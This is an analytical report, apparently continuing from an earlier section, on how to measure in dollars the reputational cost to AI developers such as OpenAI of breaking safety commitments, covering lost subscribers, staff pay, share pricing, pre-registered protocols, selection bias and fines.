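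Apptopia's usage shares can't support a conclusion like that. ChatGPT's share fell by about 5 points from August to September, by an average of 1.7 a month until January, and by 3.3 in February. The standard deviation of those six monthly changes is at least 1.4 points, and with only six changes the threshold for significance is 2.57 times that, or 3.6 points. February's fall exceeded the six-month average by 0.8 points, which is well below the threshold. But the interval around that excess runs from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 2.8, so the scandal could have driven away a tenth of ChatGPT's American daily users without producing a significant result.

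The test was unlikely to detect a loss of plausible size. Pearl reports that the QuitGPT campaign eventually claimed 4 million supporters on its website. Even if all of them had been Americans who used the app and then left for a rival, ChatGPT would have lost about 6% of its 64 million American app users. The smallest loss detectable from Apptopia's monthly shares is almost 9%.

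## Turning the indicators into an amount of money

An analyst can't compare a 6% loss of app users with a wave of resignations or a share sale at a reduced price until all three are in dollars. Converting them requires assumptions about prices, profit margins and how long the damage lasts, which can affect the result more than the indicator itself does.

### Lost customers

When a customer leaves, the company loses the profit on every payment that customer would have made. Let N be the number of customers lost, P the monthly price, and m the margin, which is the fraction of the price left after paying for the service. If a fraction r of the missing customers is still missing after each further month, then

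lost profit = N × P × m × (1 + r + r² + …) = N × P × m / (1 − r)

A half-life is easier to think about than r. If, after h months, half of the missing customers have returned or would have left anyway, then r = 2^(−1/h).

Suppose 500,000 people cancel a $20-a-month chatbot subscription after a scandal, and the margin is 50%. The company loses $5 million of profit in the first month. With a half-life of six months, r is 0.891 and the total loss is about $46 million. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, so 500,000 cancellations would be less than 0.5% of them.

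| Half-life | Lost profit |
| --- | --- |
| 1 month | $10 million |
| 6 months | $46 million |
| 1 year | $89 million |
| 2 years | $176 million |
| 3 years | $262 million |

The published data on the Pentagon deal don't give a half-life, and even a correct one might not be enough. The formula assumes a constant rate. *A generalized Bayesian framework for the analysis of subscription based businesses* (Madhavan, 2017) makes the same assumption about customers leaving subscription businesses. But customers differ, and *e-Profits* (2025) notes that long-standing ones are generally less likely to leave. Suppose half of the 500,000 have a half-life of two months and the other half have one of two years. After six months, 48% are still missing, almost the same as before, but the total loss is $96 million instead of $46 million.

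Discounting makes less difference. The standard formula in Saylor Academy's *Customer Lifetime Value* is margin × r / (1 + d − r), where d is the discount rate. At 10% a year it gives $38 million, which is low mostly because the formula leaves out the first month's payment. Adding that payment gives $43 million.

The margin is harder to choose. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, according to 龙 (2026), in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*, which would lower the estimate to $36 million. But the loss depends on how much the company saves when a subscriber leaves. OpenAI has promised to buy some $665 billion of computing capacity, so if it had capacity to spare, it would save almost nothing and lose nearly the whole $20 a month, or $92 million in total. Anthropic would have saved more in the third quarter. Rijo reports that it spent $5 billion on computing capacity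 rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. Losing a customer would have let it rent less of that capacity.

Operating margin is the wrong measure to use because it is calculated after paying for research and salaries, which stay the same when a customer leaves. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating margin was 15% that quarter after adjustments.

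Some distrustful customers stay only because they get a discount. A price cut doesn't reduce the cost of serving them, so at a 50% margin, a 5% discount for everyone reduces profit as much as losing a tenth of the customers. Nolan reports that price reductions and contractual discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Competition could explain all of these price cuts, and the total doesn't show how much, if any, went to distrustful customers.

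For business customers, the formula also has to allow for growth in spending. If a customer that spends a steady $1 million a year leaves for a year, the developer loses $1 million in revenue. If the customer's spending would have risen ninefold over that year, as the 900% retention figure in Anthropic's prospectus suggests, the loss is about $3.3 million. Growth at that rate gives implausibly large totals over longer periods, so the analyst has to choose a date when the growth stops.

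### Staff and investors

If a scandal makes staff more expensive to hire and keep,

extra pay per year = annual payroll × pay premium

OpenAI's share-based pay was reportedly more than $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about $9.2 billion a year. The study of eleven corporate scandals found that average pay rose by 1.4% to 2.7% afterwards. At OpenAI that would be $130 million to $250 million a year, before counting salaries. Applying the 12% premium for people with postgraduate degrees would raise it to $1.1 billion. These amounts are rough, since share-based pay in the accounts partly reflects grants from earlier years. But even the lowest exceeds the $46 million from lost subscriptions, so reputational damage may cost a developer more in higher pay than in lost subscribers.

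Departures can also delay a new model:

cost of delay = months of delay × monthly revenue × extra revenue the model would bring (%) × margin

*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September. If a model would have raised revenue by 10%, each month of delay in launching it costs about $210 million in profit at a 50% margin. The 10% is an assumption, but Deutscher also reports Greg Brockman as saying that OpenAI's growth picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

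Distrustful investors pay less for new shares. Suppose a company is really worth V0, but investors will provide K of new cash only at a lower pre-money valuation V. They receive a fraction K / (V + K) of a company that is then worth V0 + K. After subtracting the cash they put in, the cost to existing shareholders is

K × (V0 − V) / (V + K)

Ehsan reports that OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the company was worth the $1.4 trillion given in press reports, selling shares at the lower valuation cost existing shareholders $1.3 billion. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had thought itself worth $1.5 trillion, which would make the cost $2.2 billion. But investors had offered to buy at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, and if that was correct, existing shareholders gained $0.4 billion. Nobody has shown that distrust affected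 the price.

This formula applies only when the company's valuation falls but its business remains sound. If lost trust reduces the company's future profits, existing shareholders lose all of V0 − V, even if the company never sells another share.

### Why a share price can give a much larger figure

Two estimates of the cost of the same scandal could differ by a factor of about 270 and both be reasonable. One per cent of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is $12.5 billion, while the lost subscriptions come to $46 million.

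Much of the gap between the $3 billion and $46 million estimates comes from how long the loss lasts. The 500,000 subscribers pay $120 million a year, which is 0.24% of OpenAI's revenue. If the company lost 0.24% of its revenue permanently, it would lose about 0.24% of its value, or $3 billion. Investors value OpenAI at 25 times its annual revenue because they expect it to become far larger, so the $3 billion estimate assumes that the loss grows along with the company. The $46 million estimate assumes that half of the missing customers no longer count after six months.

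A share price also reflects customers who have not joined yet. O'Reilly's *Value of Customer Base* defines the value of a customer base as the lifetime value of current and future customers. Suppose a developer normally gains 4 million subscribers a month and a scandal cuts that by 5% for a year. The developer gains 2.4 million fewer subscribers, almost five times the 500,000 who cancelled, and a count of cancellations includes none of them. *Valuing Customers* (Gupta, Lehmann and Stuart, 2004) values whole companies, including fast-growing ones that lose money, by the future earnings expected from their customers. An analyst could value OpenAI that way with and without the scandal, but would need to forecast how many people the scandal would discourage from joining.

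The price also reflects effects on business customers, staff, the cost of raising money and the risk of new regulation. It includes expected fines and damages, which the residual method subtracts, and the effect of any unrelated news from the same days. It is therefore broader than a count of lost subscriptions but much less precise. A 1% fall in OpenAI's value is far too small to detect through Microsoft's shares, where the smallest detectable fall is 26%.

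### Double counting

Investors set a share price partly by estimating how many customers and staff the company will lose, so the price already reflects those losses. Suppose an analyst finds a $12.5 billion fall in value, $46 million of lost subscriptions, $250 million of extra pay and $1.3 billion lost by selling shares cheaply. Adding these gives $14.1 billion but counts the smaller losses twice, so the best estimate is still $12.5 billion. The smaller amounts help explain the fall, and if they explain little of it, the analyst should ask what else worried investors.

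Estimates that don't use a share price can overlap too. If researchers leave and a model comes out late, some customers will switch to a rival, and the same lost revenue appears under both delay and lost customers. The same subscription may also appear in both app revenue and card payments. Losses can be added when they come from separate groups, such as people who subscribe through an app store and companies that pay by invoice.

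Stale prices are an exception. A tender-offer price set before a scandal can't reflect the losses the scandal causes, so the analyst can subtract those losses from the old valuation.

### Combining indicators that disagree

The first check is whether the indicators move in the same direction. Agreement among a few of them is weak evidence, because three independent indicators containing only noise will all move the same way one time in four. Five such indicators will all fall together about 3% of the time. These figures assume independence, and two app panels covering the same weekend are not independent.

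If several indicators measure the same thing, the analyst can average them and give more weight to the precise ones. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) is proportional to the noise, so the usual weight is

weight = 1 / MDE²

Here are three invented estimates of how a scandal changed a developer's number of paying customers.

| Indicator | Estimate | Minimum detectable effect | Relative weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
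| Card payments | −1% | 3% | 4 |
| App-store revenue | −7% | 6% | 1 |
| Survey of subscribers | +1% | 6% | 1 |

The last two estimates differ by 8 points, just within the 8.5 that chance could produce (√(6² + 6²)). If the gap were larger, the analyst should look for a fault in one of them before averaging. The weighted average is −1.7%, and the combined minimum detectable effect is 1 / √(1/3² + 1/6² + 1/6²), or 2.4%. The result runs from a loss of 4.1% to a gain of 0.8%. For a company with $25 billion of gross profit a year, that is a loss of up to $1 billion or a gain of up to $0.2 billion. Reporting only the midpoint, a loss of about $0.4 billion, would hide the possibility that there was no loss.

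Weights of this kind allow for noise but not for bias, so a huge panel of unrepresentative people would dominate the average because its minimum detectable effect is tiny. Where doubtful assumptions matter more than noise, it is better to calculate the loss under several of them and report the range. For example, the QuitGPT campaign counted 2.5 million supporters after the Pentagon deal. Faisal cites OpenAI's late February figures of more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 900 million weekly users, so about one user in 18 paid. At OpenAI's gross margin of 39%, the lost profit would be as follows.

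| Supporters who cancelled a $20 subscription | Half-life | Lost profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in 18 | 6 months | $10 million |
| All | 6 months | $179 million |
| All | 2 years | $685 million |

The true figure could be outside this range because of what the campaign's count includes and leaves out. But even $685 million was less than 0.1% of OpenAI's valuation at the time.

### A protocol for the next event

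After a scandal, an analyst can choose among dozens of indicators, time windows and comparison companies, and some combination will usually show a loss. The remedy is to publish these choices before a scandal happens. A protocol for OpenAI might look like this.

| Decision | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Events | Every breach of a written safety commitment that a court, an auditor or OpenAI itself confirms, whether or not the press covers it |
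| Date | The first public report of the breach |
| Windows | Two trading days for share prices, 4 and 26 weeks for app use, two quarters for business revenue, one year for staff departures |
| Comparisons | The broad market for share prices; Gemini and Copilot for app use, with a separate result for each |
| Data | One supplier's whole series, downloaded once after the window closes |
| Launches | All new models from a fixed list of developers, with results including and excluding launch weeks |
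| No material cost | The 95% confidence interval excludes any loss above a threshold set in advance |

Nicolas and colleagues also chose their events by a mechanical rule. They counted a day as an event if the number of critical tweets was at least two standard deviations above its average over a moving 250-day window, and merged events less than five trading days apart. They repeated the analysis with a threshold of three standard deviations and a shorter estimation window to check that the result didn't depend on those choices.

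Their rule of discarding events within five trading days of other news would not work here, because the notable model launches of early 2026 would rule out every day from 5 February to 5 March. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a study of how share prices respond to AI, takes a better approach. It lists the five developers whose releases it treats as frontier news, measures returns around their release dates, and then repeats its main analysis without the release weeks.

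The choice of window also affects the result. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* found that investors reacted to Kimi K3 almost at once, but to R1 only after the first analyses and adoption data had come out. A two-day window after R1's release would have missed the reaction. An analyst could have captured it by choosing the window afterwards, but that method can produce a "reaction" to almost any event. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by naming a short and a long window in advance and reporting both.

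The last rule in the table prevents an analyst from treating an imprecise result as evidence of no cost. The threshold can be set at the reputational cost needed to deter the developer from breaking a promise. If breaking it gains the developer G, outsiders find out with probability p and fines are F, the reputational cost must be more than G / p − F. For a gain of $1 billion, a 50% chance of discovery and no fines, the threshold is $2 billion. The invented indicators above would then show no material cost in the first year, because they exclude a loss of more than about $1 billion. With a threshold of $0.5 billion, they would be inconclusive. Estimates based on Microsoft's share price are far too imprecise to test against either threshold.

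### The bias from studying famous scandals

Researchers study the scandals they have heard of, and a scandal often becomes famous because customers or investors reacted strongly. Suppose developers break 100 commitments, 40 of the breaches become public, and five of those become famous. The famous breaches cost $1 billion each, the other 35 public ones cost $20 million each, and the secret ones cost nothing. The average cost across all 100 breaches is $57 million. An analyst who studied only the famous cases and multiplied $1 billion by the 40% chance of discovery would get $400 million, about seven times the true average.

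Noise adds to the exaggeration. If a scandal truly costs 3% and the minimum detectable effect is 9%, any significant loss a study finds must be at least three times the true loss. If journals and newspapers prefer significant results, those are the estimates people will read.

Other biases lead to underestimating the cost. A start-up that collapses after a scandal leaves little data, while a company like OpenAI can lose many customers and still grow. Companies may also work hardest to settle or hide the cases that would hurt them most.

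An incident database helps only partly. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. The study's matched sample also leaves out private developers, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. A better sample would start from a list of commitments and check each one for breaches, which would also give an estimate of p. It would still miss undiscovered breaches.

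### Whether breaking a commitment is free

Even if studies keep finding no cost, a developer could lose money by breaking its commitments if the losses are rare but very large. Suppose one scandal in twenty destroys a fifth of a developer's value and the others cost nothing. The average cost is 1% of the developer's value, or $12.5 billion for OpenAI, but a study of ten scandals has a 60% chance of including none of the costly ones. The OpenAI staff letter of 2023 suggests that a scandal could destroy that much of a developer's value.

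Losses can also come late, for example when a business customer waits for its annual contract to expire before leaving. Other losses are legal. The EU's AI Act allows fines for prohibited practices of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, or about $3.5 billion for OpenAI. Allmendinger and colleagues cite these fines as one way to make harm expensive for AI companies. Such a fine is not a reputational cost, and a company would not incur one by breaking a purely voluntary promise, but a scandal can lead politicians to make the promise compulsory. That threat is weaker than it seems, because new rules would also burden rivals that had kept their promises.

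One reason to take the null results seriously is that even managers may be unable to find a loss in their own accounts, as the cautious wording of Anthropic's prospectus suggests. A loss they can't find probably won't affect their choice of launch date, unless they fear a disaster. A delayed loss also counts for less. At a discount rate of 10%, losing $1 billion in five years is equivalent to losing $620 million today, and it matters even less to a manager who expects to have sold their shares by then.

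The filings of listed companies also suggest that some harms cost the companies little. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of incidents in which an AI system failed, but for only 2% of those that harmed society broadly, for example through disinformation. They could not tell whether the incidents without a matching disclosure cost the companies nothing or had costs that went unreported. They think it more likely that these incidents cost nothing, because companies disclosed the relevant risk more often for incidents involving privacy and discrimination, where the victims can complain or sue. Many safety commitments protect the general public, who can't easily complain or sue.

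The measurements are too imprecise to show whether the Pentagon deal gained or lost OpenAI money, even leaving aside whether the company broke a commitment. If its contract was worth $200 million, like Anthropic's, a 39% margin would give a profit of $78 million. Estimates of the revenue lost from subscriptions range from $10 million to $685 million, or from about 13% of that profit to almost nine times it.

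A legislator can set a fine without a better estimate of the reputational cost. With the $1 billion gain and 50% chance of discovery used above, a fine of slightly more than $2 billion makes the breach unprofitable even if the reputational cost is zero. AI safety institutes, which evaluate models for governments, have no power to impose fines.
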